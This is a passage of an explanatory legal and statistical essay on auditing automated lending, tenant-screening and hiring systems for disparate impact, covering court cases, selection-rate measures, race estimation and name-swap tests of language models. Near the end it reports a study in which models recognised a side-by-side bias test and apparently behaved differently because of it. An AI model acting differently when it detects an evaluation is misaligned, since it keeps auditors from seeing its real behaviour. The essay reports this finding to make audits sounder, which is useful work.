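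*Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) was an obstacle for these borrowers. In that employment case, the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue as one class over decisions that the company had left to local managers, because one manager might use that freedom quite differently from another. In *Rodriguez v. National City Bank* (2013), the Third Circuit applied the same reasoning to discretionary mortgage pricing and refused to certify a class of Black and Hispanic borrowers. Cities that sued banks had related problems. The Texas court cited Los Angeles's case against Wells Fargo for the point that the lack of a policy cannot be the challenged practice, because a court would have nothing to remove. It also cited a case in which Miami had combined eight years of Bank of America's loans, although the bank's policies had changed during that time.

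A scoring formula avoids most of these difficulties because it gives two applicants with the same data the same score, whichever branch they visit. The challenger can point to one rule instead of having to show that hundreds of loan officers behaved alike. Yet when Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2022, nobody had successfully used disparate impact to challenge a credit score. They attribute this partly to regulators' generous view of what counts as business necessity. They also find credible lenders' argument that scoring gives minority applicants more access to credit than other methods do. A formula therefore makes the practice easier to identify, but also easier for the lender to defend at the second step.

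### What counts as the practice in an automated system

Letting staff override an automated system brings discretion back into the process. Suppose software scores 1,000 rental applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. The landlord accepts everyone who scores at least 600, and leasing staff may make exceptions for the rest. They accept 105 of the 300 people in group A who score below 600, but only 45 of the 450 in group B.

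| What the auditor tests | Accepted in group A | Accepted in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a cut-off of 600 | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Same score with a cut-off of 560 | 82% | 73% | 9 points |
| Score with a cut-off of 600, plus staff exceptions | 80.5% | 59.5% | 21 points |

The software is identical in all three rows. An auditor who tested only the score and its current cut-off would miss the 6 of the 21 points that come from the staff. One who looked only at final decisions would find the whole gap but might blame the software for all of it. An auditor also cannot calculate a gap in acceptances from the score alone, because a score has no selection rate until somebody sets a cut-off.

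Testing a single input is usually less informative. Suppose the score counts both missed payments and debts in collection. Many people have both, so if the developer retrains the model without one of them, the new model will put more weight on the other and the gap may barely change, while removing both could shrink it considerably. In that case, an auditor who removed one input at a time would wrongly clear both. Title VII lets a plaintiff challenge a whole decision process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. The Fair Housing Act has no such provision, but nothing in it prevents a plaintiff from naming the whole model as the practice.

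Outsiders often have to challenge a system without seeing how it works. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, Black homeowners in Illinois who sued without that knowledge allege that the insurer's software for detecting suspicious claims subjected them to more scrutiny and delay than white policyholders. In September 2023, a federal judge dismissed part of the complaint but let a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act go forward. The ruling decided only that the homeowners had alleged enough to continue. The challenge to the apartment owners in the Fifth Circuit did not get that far.

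### The criminal-record filter

Two lawsuits against one tenant-screening company show how much a disparate impact claim depends on who sets the screening rule. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, later renamed SafeRent Solutions, sold landlords a program called CrimSAFE, which searched a database of more than half a billion criminal records. The program sorted offences into 36 types and divided each type into four levels, from felony convictions to minor charges. Landlords chose how many years back to count records in each of the 144 resulting categories, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges.

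In 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move her son Mikhail into her apartment building in Connecticut. An accident had left him unable to walk or talk. The landlord, WinnResidential, ran his name through CrimSAFE, which returned the message "Record(s) Found". The record was a shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania that the authorities there later withdrew. The leasing agent could not see this because WinnResidential had chosen to hide the details from its on-site staff. She told Ms Arroyo that the company had denied the application. WinnResidential let him move in about 14 months later and paid $50,000 to settle a separate state complaint.

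Ms Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center also sued CoreLogic, arguing that the program had a disparate impact on Hispanic and Black applicants. After a ten-day trial, the judge in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2023) ruled for the company on this claim. She found that the landlord decided who saw the full reports, which records mattered, how staff reviewed them and whom to accept. CoreLogic had advertised in 2015 that the software delivered "an accept/decline leasing decision" to the landlord's staff, but the judge gave more weight to newer materials in which the company told landlords to follow their own policies.

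The federal government urged the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that a screening company can be liable even if it does not make the rental decision (Law360, 2023). In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols.* (2026), the Second Circuit agreed that the Fair Housing Act does not exclude any type of defendant. CoreLogic still won because it was not the proximate cause of the denial, which under the court's standard requires the harm to occur at the first step after the defendant's conduct. The landlord's choices came between CoreLogic's software and Mr Arroyo's rejection, so CoreLogic was not liable even though it could have foreseen the result.

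Ms Arroyo's best reply was that the landlord had exercised judgement only in name. The court accepted that a company could be responsible if it used the decision-maker as "a mere conduit". Some evidence supported her, since the leasing agent had seen little more than "Record(s) Found" and WinnResidential had told a state commission that it trusted the results. But WinnResidential was applying its own policy, because it had chosen which records triggered that message and which staff could see them. The decision is reasonable on these facts, but it would be much less persuasive if the vendor had set the rule and landlords had simply obeyed it.

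The appeals court also held that the Fair Housing Center had no right to sue, because an organisation cannot create an injury for itself by spending money to oppose a practice. This ended the claim about Black applicants, which only the Center had been allowed to bring at trial, and makes future cases depend more on individuals such as Ms Arroyo.

A single pass or fail could not have covered every use of CrimSAFE, because each landlord's 144 settings made a different rule. At trial the company showed that the program flagged 6% of applicants, while an unfiltered search flagged 14% of the same applicants. This is a large reduction, but without figures by race we cannot tell whether the filter narrowed the disparity. If the unfiltered search had flagged 20% of one group and 10% of another, and the filter had flagged 9% and 3%, the gap would have shrunk from 10 percentage points to 6, but the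 first group would have gone from twice as likely to be flagged to three times as likely.

### The tenant score

The other lawsuit, *Louis v. SafeRent*, concerned a tenant score that the company sold under its new name. Greater Boston Legal Services represented Massachusetts renters who used housing vouchers (*Preliminary Approval of Settlement Granted in Ground-Breaking Discrimination Class Action*, 2024). According to Cohen Milstein, another of the renters' law firms, landlords could not adjust the score, and it did not account for vouchers even though public housing authorities pay on average over 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. On a $2,000 apartment, the tenant would owe about $540, but a score that ignores the voucher rates the tenant as if they owed the full $2,000.

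SafeRent asked the judge to dismiss the case because landlords, not SafeRent, decided whom to accept. The judge refused after the renters and the Justice Department argued that the score still affected access to housing (Fortune, 2024). This ruling is compatible with CoreLogic's win, because a judge at that stage has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, whereas CoreLogic won after a trial on the evidence. It is at least as important that landlords using CrimSAFE chose which records counted, while SafeRent controlled its own formula.

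SafeRent's policy was to score voucher holders with a formula that left out their vouchers. The renters were therefore challenging an actual policy, unlike Los Angeles, whose claim was defeated by a missing one. Leaving out the vouchers explained why the score might harm voucher holders, and the company could have tested that explanation by adding vouchers to the model and rerunning it.

No court decided whether it was right, because SafeRent settled for $2.275 million. The final approval order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2024) defined the class by causation, covering applicants whom landlords had denied housing "because of their SafeRent Score". For five years SafeRent must leave scores, and any accept or decline recommendation based on them, out of certain reports. Customers who still want a score must certify that the applicant does not hold a voucher,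 according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). Jurimatic's case summary, *Mary Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC, et al*, adds that SafeRent may use a replacement scoring system only if NFHA or a similar organisation approves it. That last term in effect requires an outside audit, but the settlement sets no precedent for other vendors.

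Employment law has so far made a similar distinction. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a rejected job applicant sue Workday, whose software screens candidates for many employers. The judge reasoned that employers might have delegated part of their hiring decisions to Workday, which would make it their agent, and Title VII covers agents. She contrasted this with software that mechanically applies an employer's own criteria. As in the SafeRent ruling, the judge assumed that the plaintiff's description of the software was true.

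HUD dropped its proposed vendor defence, so a landlord that relies on someone else's software remains responsible for its own decisions. *CoreLogic* strengthens the case for suing the landlord first.

### The object of the audit

An auditor should test the complete rule that one company used to turn applications into decisions, over a period in which the rule did not change. The auditor should record the version of the model, the cut-off, the settings and what staff did with the results. If a lender retrained its model in June, the auditor should test the decisions from before and after separately, because pooling them would repeat Miami's mistake. The auditor should measure the disparity in final decisions, then rerun the process without the staff exceptions, with another cut-off, or without groups of related inputs, to find out which part causes the disparity.

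Whether part of a decision system caused a disparity depends on what would replace that part if the auditor removed it. If a lender's model rejected an applicant whom the lender's remaining rules would have accepted, the model caused that rejection, however badly loan officers might have behaved. The lender may prefer to compare the model with the loan officers it used before, and the model may well look better, but whether another method would do less harm is a question for the third step of the test.

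If customers choose the settings of a vendor's product, the vendor's auditor can test the defaults and the most common configurations, but cannot clear every landlord who buys the software. The auditor should also count how often customers override the software's recommendation. If landlords reject 99% of the people whom the vendor's formula marks "decline", the fact that landlords make the final decision is a weak reason to leave the vendor out of the audit.

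Some causes of a disparity lie outside the decision rule. In Dallas, developers never applied to build in the white areas. A lender that advertises mainly in white neighbourhoods may likewise receive few Black applicants. An audit that begins with submitted applications cannot detect this, so the auditor should either examine the advertising too or state in writing that the verdict does not cover it.

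## Measuring the disparity

After choosing which decisions to test, an auditor calculates the disparity. Courts and statisticians use several measures, which can lead to different conclusions about the same model. The invented lender's baseline model approves 60% of the 6,000 applicants from group A and 45% of the 4,000 from group B.

### Size, chance and importance

The gap is the difference between the two selection rates, $p_A - p_B$, which is 15 percentage points here. The adverse impact ratio is the disadvantaged group's rate divided by the advantaged group's, $p_B / p_A$. Here it is 0.75, so an applicant from group B is three-quarters as likely to get a loan as one from group A.

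Chance alone produces some difference between any two groups. A test of statistical significance shows how rarely chance would produce a gap this large if both groups had the same probability of approval. One common version is

$$z = \frac{p_A - p_B}{\sqrt{p\,(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

where $p$ is the selection rate for everyone together (54%) and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of applicants. The bottom of the fraction is the typical size of a gap due to chance, about 1.02 points for this lender, so z is about 14.7. By convention, a z beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level, because chance would produce one less than one time in 20. A z of 14.7 rules out chance for all practical purposes.

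If the lender had only 100 applicants and the same selection rates, it would approve 36 of 60 people in group A and 18 of 40 in group B. The gap and the ratio would not change, and the model could be the same, but z would fall to about 1.5. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The auditor would need roughly 180 applicants for a 15-point gap to be significant.

Statistical significance depends on sample size, which makes it easy to manipulate. If the lender's 10,000 applicants were split evenly among 100 branches and the auditor tested each branch separately, about two-thirds of the branches would show no significant gap. With a million applicants, a gap of 0.2 percentage points would be significant.

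Practical significance means that a disparity is large enough to matter. It has no standard formula, but one useful figure is the number of extra people in group B who would get loans if the lender approved them at group A's rate, $n_B(p_A - p_B)$. For the invented lender, this is 600 people. For a lender with a million applicants, 40% of them from group B, the gap of 0.2 percentage points would mean 800 fewer loans for group B. A judge might reasonably call that gap trivial because it barely changes any one person's chances, or serious because it affects so many people.

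Courts have used the chi-squared test, which is equivalent to the z-score above when there are two groups, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. According to Raghavan and Kim in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, courts commonly require statistical significance at the 10%, 5% or 1% level, and some also consider practical significance. No fixed formula combines statistical and practical significance.

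### The four-fifths rule

Software developers often use a simpler threshold, under which a model fails if its adverse impact ratio is below 0.8. This four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies issued in 1978. The agencies wanted employers to validate any hiring test with an adverse impact, meaning to show by detailed study that it was related to the job. Employers therefore needed to know what counted as an adverse impact. Under the Guidelines, the agencies would generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and would generally not treat a higher ratio that way.

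Raghavan and Kim explain that the four-fifths rule was meant only to guide where the agencies directed their attention. Under the Guidelines, a smaller disparity could still count if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if it was based on small numbers. The Supreme Court remarked in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that the rule had been only a rule of thumb for the courts. Appeals courts have ruled both for and against employers on each side of the four-fifths threshold. The Guidelines apply only to employment, so a lender that cites the rule has borrowed it from another field.

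Raghavan and Kim's examples show how crude the four-fifths rule is. An employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails it, with a ratio of 0.75. An employer that hires 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants passes, with a ratio of 0.81, although the gap in percentage points is 34 times as large. The result also depends on whether the auditor compares acceptance rates or rejection rates. If a landlord accepts 98% of one group and 92% of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.94, but the second group is four times as likely to be rejected.

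The invented lender's alternative model approves 58% of group A and 50% of group B, a ratio of 0.86, so it would pass the four-fifths rule. But the z-score is about 7.9, so the disparity is almost certainly not due to chance. A lender that treated 0.8 as the legal limit would wrongly conclude that it had nothing to justify.

Raghavan and Kim worry most about developers who build the rule into a model's training. Vendors of hiring software commonly test a model, remove inputs that contribute to a disparity, and rebuild it until it passes. This can reduce legal risk without revealing why the disparity arose. But Raghavan and Kim acknowledge that pressure to reduce disparities can also lead firms to look for equally accurate models that do less harm. The rule works reasonably well as a prompt for further investigation, as long as nobody treats a pass as a finding of compliance.

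Its official basis, the Guidelines, may soon disappear. In a June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel objected that an employer often cannot know whether it has an adverse impact until it studies its results, which in the Office's view brings race into the evaluation of nearly every employment practice. This is true, but the objection applies to the first step of any disparate impact test, since finding a disparity between groups requires sorting people into groups. The EEOC then announced that it planned to rescind the Guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027 (National Law Review, *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*, 2026). It has sent the rescission to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The courts' statistical tests do not depend on the Guidelines, so the rescission would have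 little effect on an auditor who uses those tests.

### Who counts as an applicant

The denominator of a selection rate is the number of applicants, but the law does not fully define who counts as one. Suppose the invented lender's website lets people quickly check whether they are likely to get a loan, and 500 people from group A and 1,000 from group B give up after a discouraging answer. If the auditor counts them as applicants, the adverse impact ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.65.

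| Whom the auditor compares | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who completed an application | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |
| The same people, plus those who gave up after the quick check | 55% | 36% | 0.65 |
| Only applicants who would repay | 62% | 52% | 0.83 |

The Guidelines recognised a similar problem in hiring. If an employer discourages minority candidates, its selection rates may be deceptively equal because only the strongest of them apply. An employer that recruits widely among minority candidates may look worse as a result. Some software involves no applications. Raghavan and Kim give the example of a program that searches a job platform and recommends ten people to a recruiter. The pool could be everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or everyone with suitable qualifications, and each could give a different result.

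An auditor who tests a model before its launch has to predict who will apply. A firm could make its results look better by adding well-qualified people from the disadvantaged group to the test data. Even if the firm predicts honestly, the results may not hold elsewhere, since a model that selects groups at equal rates in New York may not do so in Atlanta. The auditor should state which population each figure comes from and repeat the test on real applicants after the launch.

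### Whether to adjust for creditworthiness

The last row of the table assumes that the model approves 3,350 of the 5,400 people in group A who would repay, and 1,650 of the 3,200 in group B. Restricting the comparison to people who would repay moves the ratio above four-fifths. A real lender does not know whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it would have to use some measure of creditworthiness instead.

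Kumar and colleagues point out that courts usually expect a comparison of qualified applicants in credit cases, and that federal agencies have preferred statistics that control for factors that affect creditworthiness, such as a conditional marginal effects test. This test estimates how much belonging to group B changes the probability of approval for applicants who are otherwise alike, for instance in income and debt.

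An auditor can easily control for too much. If the auditor controls for every input to a scoring formula, the estimated effect of group membership will be zero, however many people from group B the formula rejects. An auditor who controlled for diplomas and test scores would likewise have found no racial disparity in Duke Power's requirements. That auditor would have assumed that the diploma and the tests were legitimate qualifications, which was the point in dispute.

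The auditor should adjust the comparison only for requirements that the lender can justify without relying on the model, such as being old enough to sign a contract. At the second step, the lender has the burden of proving that the model's inputs measure creditworthiness. Controlling for those inputs at the first step would shift that burden to the challenger. A court may want an adjusted comparison anyway, so the auditor should report the unadjusted figures alongside it and list every variable used in the adjustment.

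### Which cut-off to use

The ratio also depends on how selective the lender is. Suppose that scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the current cut-off produces the invented lender's approval rates. Moving the cut-off would then change the results as follows.

| Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 8 points | 0.91 |
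| 75% | 62% | 13 points | 0.82 |
| 60% | 45% | 15 points | 0.75 |
| 30% | 18% | 12 points | 0.61 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | 0.48 |

The score is the same in every row, but a lender could pass the four-fifths rule by approving more people and fail it by approving fewer. The gap is widest near the middle, so the two measures can move in opposite directions when a lender tightens its standards.

Kumar and colleagues mention another measure with some history in credit cases, the standardised mean difference. If the auditor applies it to scores, it is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation:

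$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{s}$$

In this example $d$ is about 0.38 in every row because it does not depend on the cut-off. That makes it useful when a vendor sells one score to many lenders, or when a lender also uses the score to set interest rates. But it does not show how many people lose a loan, so an auditor of one lender should begin with approvals at the cut-off the lender uses.

Some employers have no cut-off and instead rank candidates and interview down the list until they fill the job. Raghavan and Kim warn that a test of who passes a notional threshold may miss the harm in these cases. A program could put equal shares of two groups in its top half but fill the top ten places almost entirely from one of them. The auditor should measure who reaches the part of the list the employer reads.

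### Whether error rates matter

Selection rates don't measure whether a model's predictions are right. Raghavan and Kim observe that a model that chose people at random would pass any test that compares selection rates. They recommend that auditors also report the model's overall accuracy, its accuracy for each group, and whether it is calibrated, meaning that people with the same score have the same outcomes regardless of group.

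These measures can conflict. The invented lender turns down 48% of the people in group B who would repay, but only 38% of those in group A. Yet 8.3% of its borrowers from group B would default, compared with 6.9% from group A. Someone who looked only at defaults, the sole measure in HUD's abandoned outcome-prediction defence, might conclude that the lender was too generous to group B.

An auditor can measure error rates only with reliable outcome data. A developer has outcomes for the people in its training data, but not for those the model rejects after launch. The outcomes can also be biased. If managers have given women unfairly low performance reviews, a hiring model that reproduces those reviews will look accurate for both sexes. A comparison of selection rates does not use the reviews, so this bias cannot hide the disparity.

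Error rates are a poor substitute for selection rates at the first step, because that step concerns who gets the loan or the job. They are much more useful for finding out why a disparity exists and whether the firm can justify it.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

An auditor can't do any of these calculations without knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race. Mortgage lenders are the main exception, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires them to collect and report it. Other lenders may ask applicants to volunteer the information so that they can test their own compliance, but Kumar and colleagues found that lenders very rarely do, perhaps because they fear the data would help someone sue them.

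The usual substitute is a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has used in some enforcement actions. It begins with the racial mix of people who share the applicant's surname, then updates it with the applicant's address:

$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(g \mid r')}$$

Here $r$ is a racial group, $s$ is the surname and $g$ is the neighbourhood. $P(g \mid r)$ is the share of the group's whole population that lives in that neighbourhood. Suppose 30% of people with the applicant's surname belong to group B and the rest to group A, and a member of group B is three times as likely as a member of group A to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The probability that the applicant belongs to group B is then 0.3 × 3 divided by (0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1), or about 56%.

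An auditor who assigned each applicant to the more likely group would mislabel some of them, which would distort the measured disparity. If the method mislabelled 10% of group A and 20% of group B at random, the invented lender's selection rates would appear to be 58% and 47%. The ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.82, enough to pass the four-fifths rule.

The mistakes may also exaggerate a disparity, because they are not random. BISG most easily identifies members of group B who live in mostly group B neighbourhoods. Suppose half of the lender's group B applicants live in such neighbourhoods and 40% of them are approved, while the other half live elsewhere and 50% of them are approved. If BISG correctly identified everyone in the first half and mistook everyone in the second half for group A, the approval rates would appear to be 57.5% for group A and 40% for group B, a ratio of 0.70.

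Auditors can instead use the probabilities as weights, so that the applicant in the example counts as 0.56 of a person in group B and 0.44 of a person in group A. This avoids treating a guess about race as certain, but it measures the gap correctly only if approval rates do not differ by race among people with the same surname and neighbourhood. If applicants from group B are approved less often than neighbours from group A who share their surname, weighting will understate the gap.

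The size of the error depends on the lender's applicants, so an error rate from a national sample may not apply. A lender that also makes mortgages can run BISG on its mortgage applicants, compare the estimates with their recorded race, and calculate the disparity with each. People who want car loans may differ from people who want mortgages, but this check is much better than assuming the method works. If the system could either pass or fail within the range of error, the auditor should call the result inconclusive.

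### Swapping names on identical files

Another kind of test avoids the need for race data by inventing the applicants. Researchers send out applications that differ only in the name, using some names common among Black Americans and others common among white Americans. In the largest such study of human recruiters, which sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applications with white names. Researchers now run the same test on large language models, which employers can use to screen résumés.

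A name-swap test detects disparate treatment, because the name is the only thing that could have changed the decision, but it cannot rule out disparate impact. The invented lender's model does not use names as an input, so it would give both versions of every file the same score, and its 15-point gap would remain. Duke Power would also have passed the test, since it required a diploma regardless of the applicant's name.

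Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models in this way. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. Each model read one profile at a time and decided, yes or no, whether the candidate should get a phone screening.

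In a paired test, only the pairs with different answers contain information about bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, said yes to only the white name in 953 pairs and to only the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total. To check whether chance could explain it, the researchers used McNemar's test:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

With $b$ = 953 and $c$ = 443, the result is about 186, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The equivalent z-score is about 13.6, close to the invented lender's 14.7, although the lender's gap is seven times as large.

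None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of these results lose significance after correcting for testing 14 models. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave well first overshot and then moved closer to neutral. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and their evidence about older models comes from GPT-3.5-turbo alone. A preference for Black names is still a legal problem, because Title VII also protects white applicants from disparate treatment.

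Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less bias in five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, asking the models to rate applicants, make yes-or-no decisions or rank four candidates. They chose 36 comparisons between groups in advance. One or two would probably look significant by chance, so they corrected for multiple comparisons, and no difference remained significant. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by only about 0.2 percentage points.

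Vohra and Ravikiran's finding about the test itself is more useful to auditors. When four identical applications appeared side by side under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a detail such as a hobby. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. A side-by-side test like this is almost useless, because a model may behave differently when it does not recognise a test. The researchers also hid the comparison among applications of varying quality and again found no significant bias, but being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a place, which was at least as large as any effect of race or sex they measured in the rankings.

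They also added disparities of known size to the triage rankings to test whether their method could detect them. It reliably detected the large ones but not the smallest. Auditors should do the same check, because a finding of no bias means little if the test could not have detected any.

Names are also a weak signal of race. A real application may reveal race through the applicant's dialect, college or club memberships. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that in a study by Tonneau and colleagues with over 14.8 million prompts, the size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on which signal the researchers chose. A model that ignores names could still give lower scores to candidates who write in a dialect common among Black Americans.

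An employer that uses a language model to screen résumés therefore needs both kinds of test. Gao and colleagues recount that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. A name-swap test that found no difference would help Workday answer an accusation that names affect its software's results, but it would need the selection rates of actual applicants to answer a claim of disparate impact.

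## Justifying the model: business necessity and predictive accuracy

Once a challenger has shown that a model causes a disparity, the company has to justify using the model. Companies usually point to the model's accuracy. Whether that is enough depends partly on the law's wording and partly on what the model predicts accurately.

### The wording in employment, housing and lending

Title VII requires a hiring practice with a disparate impact to be both job related and "consistent with business necessity". Courts disagree about how much the second phrase adds. Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the EEOC in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* that some courts look for the "manifest relationship" of *Griggs*, while others want a significant correlation with job performance. An imperfect test can meet either standard. The Third Circuit was stricter in *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation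 Authority* (1999), holding that a cut-off score with a disparate impact must measure the minimum qualifications for doing the job successfully.

Employers usually support a test with a validation study, and the Uniform Guidelines describe three kinds. In content validation, the test is a sample of the work, such as a typing test for a typist. In criterion validation, the employer shows statistically that people with higher scores do the job better. In construct validation, the employer shows that the test measures a trait, such as honesty, and that the trait matters for important parts of the job. A model trained on old personnel files does not sample the work, so an employer who uses one needs a criterion or construct study.

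Courts sometimes examine validation studies closely. In *Ernst v. City of Chicago* (2016), women who had failed a physical test for paramedic jobs won on appeal. *Disparate-impact claims in employment and housing*, in Advocate Magazine, credits the Seventh Circuit's detailed examination of the city's validation evidence. Employers also win some cases, and *Algorithmic Accountability*, by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, cites a Ninth Circuit decision that upheld California's basic skills test for teachers because the cut-offs reflected reasonable judgements about minimum competence.

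Under HUD's 2013 rule, a housing or mortgage practice must be necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest". This gives the defendant more freedom to choose its aim than it would have under a rule tied to a specific job. In credit, a federal court in Illinois required a "manifest relationship to the creditworthiness of the applicant" in *A.B. & S. Auto Service v. South Shore Bank* (1997). Neither field has validation rules as detailed as the Guidelines. A 1997 bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, came closest. The OCC would accept an input to a credit score if it was statistically related to loan performance and had "an understandable relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness.

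### The usual defence of a model

A company that relies on accuracy is making an argument with three premises:

1. The company has a legitimate aim, such as lending to people who will repay.
2. The target variable, meaning the outcome that the developers trained the model to predict, captures that aim.
3. The model predicts the target.

The company concludes that the disparity is justified, but it tends to offer evidence only for the last premise, because its data scientists have already tested that one.

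Even an ordinary business may be unable to justify its model's aim. Lenders earn more from borrowers who do not compare offers, and a lender could train a model to find these borrowers and charge them more. Such people may live where few lenders operate, or may have stopped shopping around after earlier rejections. Bartlett and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of pricing raises costs for minority borrowers. They argue that only creditworthiness can justify a disparity in lending, and cite *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), where a court rejected "market forces" as a justification for racial differences in loan terms. That is a strong claim for a rule that rests largely on trial-court decisions. Still, a lender that cannot separate its prediction of default from its prediction of profit is in a weak position to justify a disparity.

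### Choosing the wrong target

The best-known example of a bad target is an algorithm from the insurer UnitedHealth that hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra help. It was supposed to find the sickest patients, but its developers had trained it to predict the cost of their care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, found that Black patients had incurred lower costs than equally ill white patients. At the score that automatically flagged a patient for extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Selecting equally sick patients regardless of race would have raised the Black share of those flagged from 17.7% to 46.5%.

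The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups, so an auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem only because they also had records of the patients' health.

Courts have also rejected measures that don't match their stated purpose. New York once awarded scholarships for high school achievement based on SAT scores, which put girls at a disadvantage. In *Sharif v. New York State Education Department* (1989), a federal judge found no manifest relationship between the scores and high school achievement. The SAT might still have predicted college grades, but that was not the scholarships' stated purpose.

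Employers have an especially wide choice of targets because "good employee" has no natural measure. They could use sales, supervisors' ratings or hours spent in the office. Using hours would penalise women who do the same work in less time because they have to collect their children. Barocas and Selbst stress that reasonable people will define a good employee differently and that each definition may affect protected groups differently. The choice of target therefore needs its own justification, however accurately the model predicts it.

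### Biased labels and missing outcomes

A sensible target can still be badly recorded. Researchers call the recorded outcomes labels, and they call it label bias when errors in the records differ between groups. Suppose 10% of borrowers in each of two groups miss their payments, but a lender's staff waive half of the defaults in group A and only a fifth in group B. The records will show default rates of 5% and 8%. A model trained on them will treat traits that are more common in group B as signs of risk. Arrest records have a similar flaw as a measure of crime if police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily.

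Barocas and Selbst warn that standard validity tests will not detect bias in an employer's or lender's records, because there are no unbiased records for comparison. The auditor needs a second measure that does not share the bias, even if it is less precise, because more data of the same kind will not help.

Lenders also observe repayment only among the people they approve, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Bartlett and colleagues describe a loan officer who approves applicants in low-paid occupations only if they are well dressed, which happens to predict repayment. Suppose 1,000 such applicants apply, the officer approves 200, and 190 of them repay. The repayment rate in the records is 95%. If 560 of the other 800 would have repaid, the rate for all 1,000 is 75%, and a model trained on the records with data on occupation but not dress will greatly overestimate the group's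 repayment rate.

Wrongly rejecting someone who would have repaid is harder to discover than lending to someone who defaults. A lender that has always refused people without a credit history has no record of any of them repaying, so it can't use its own data to check whether a new model is right to refuse them too. It could learn more by lending to a small random sample of people the model would reject, or by finding out whether rejected applicants repaid other lenders. Both methods cost money, and applicants who found credit elsewhere may be better risks than the rest of those rejected.

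### Whether accuracy is enough

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) doubt that the business necessity defence would exclude many models, even if the aim, the target and the records are all sound. Developers build predictive models by searching for correlations, so a model that a company uses will nearly always predict something. If a correlation with a job-related trait is enough, almost any such model is justified. Barocas and Selbst feared that the law would therefore allow data mining to worsen existing inequalities.

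Barocas and Selbst distinguish models that are "not good enough", because of faulty data, from models that are "too good", because they accurately detect traits that society distributes unequally. Evolv, a company that predicted how long employees would stay, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. It dropped this input because housing segregation links distance to race. Other companies kept it, and they could probably have validated it under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how relevant an input must be to outweigh its correlation with race.

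Large datasets make the statistical standard even easier to meet. With 100,000 records, a correlation of 0.01 between a score and job performance is significant at the 5% level, although the score explains only 0.01% of the variation in performance. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* therefore proposes replacing fixed significance tests with a flexible test of reasonableness, and basing validity on an analysis of the job's essential functions. Tobia, in *Disparate Statistics*, similarly argues that the size of an effect matters most at the business necessity step.

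Courts could instead insist, as in *Lanning*, that a practice measure only the minimum requirement. Barocas and Selbst expected this standard to almost end the use of data mining in hiring. The standard looks more workable in lending, because a lender can calculate its minimum. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying. A lender that rejects everyone below 90% would have to explain why, even if its predictions were perfect.

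### Requiring an explanation

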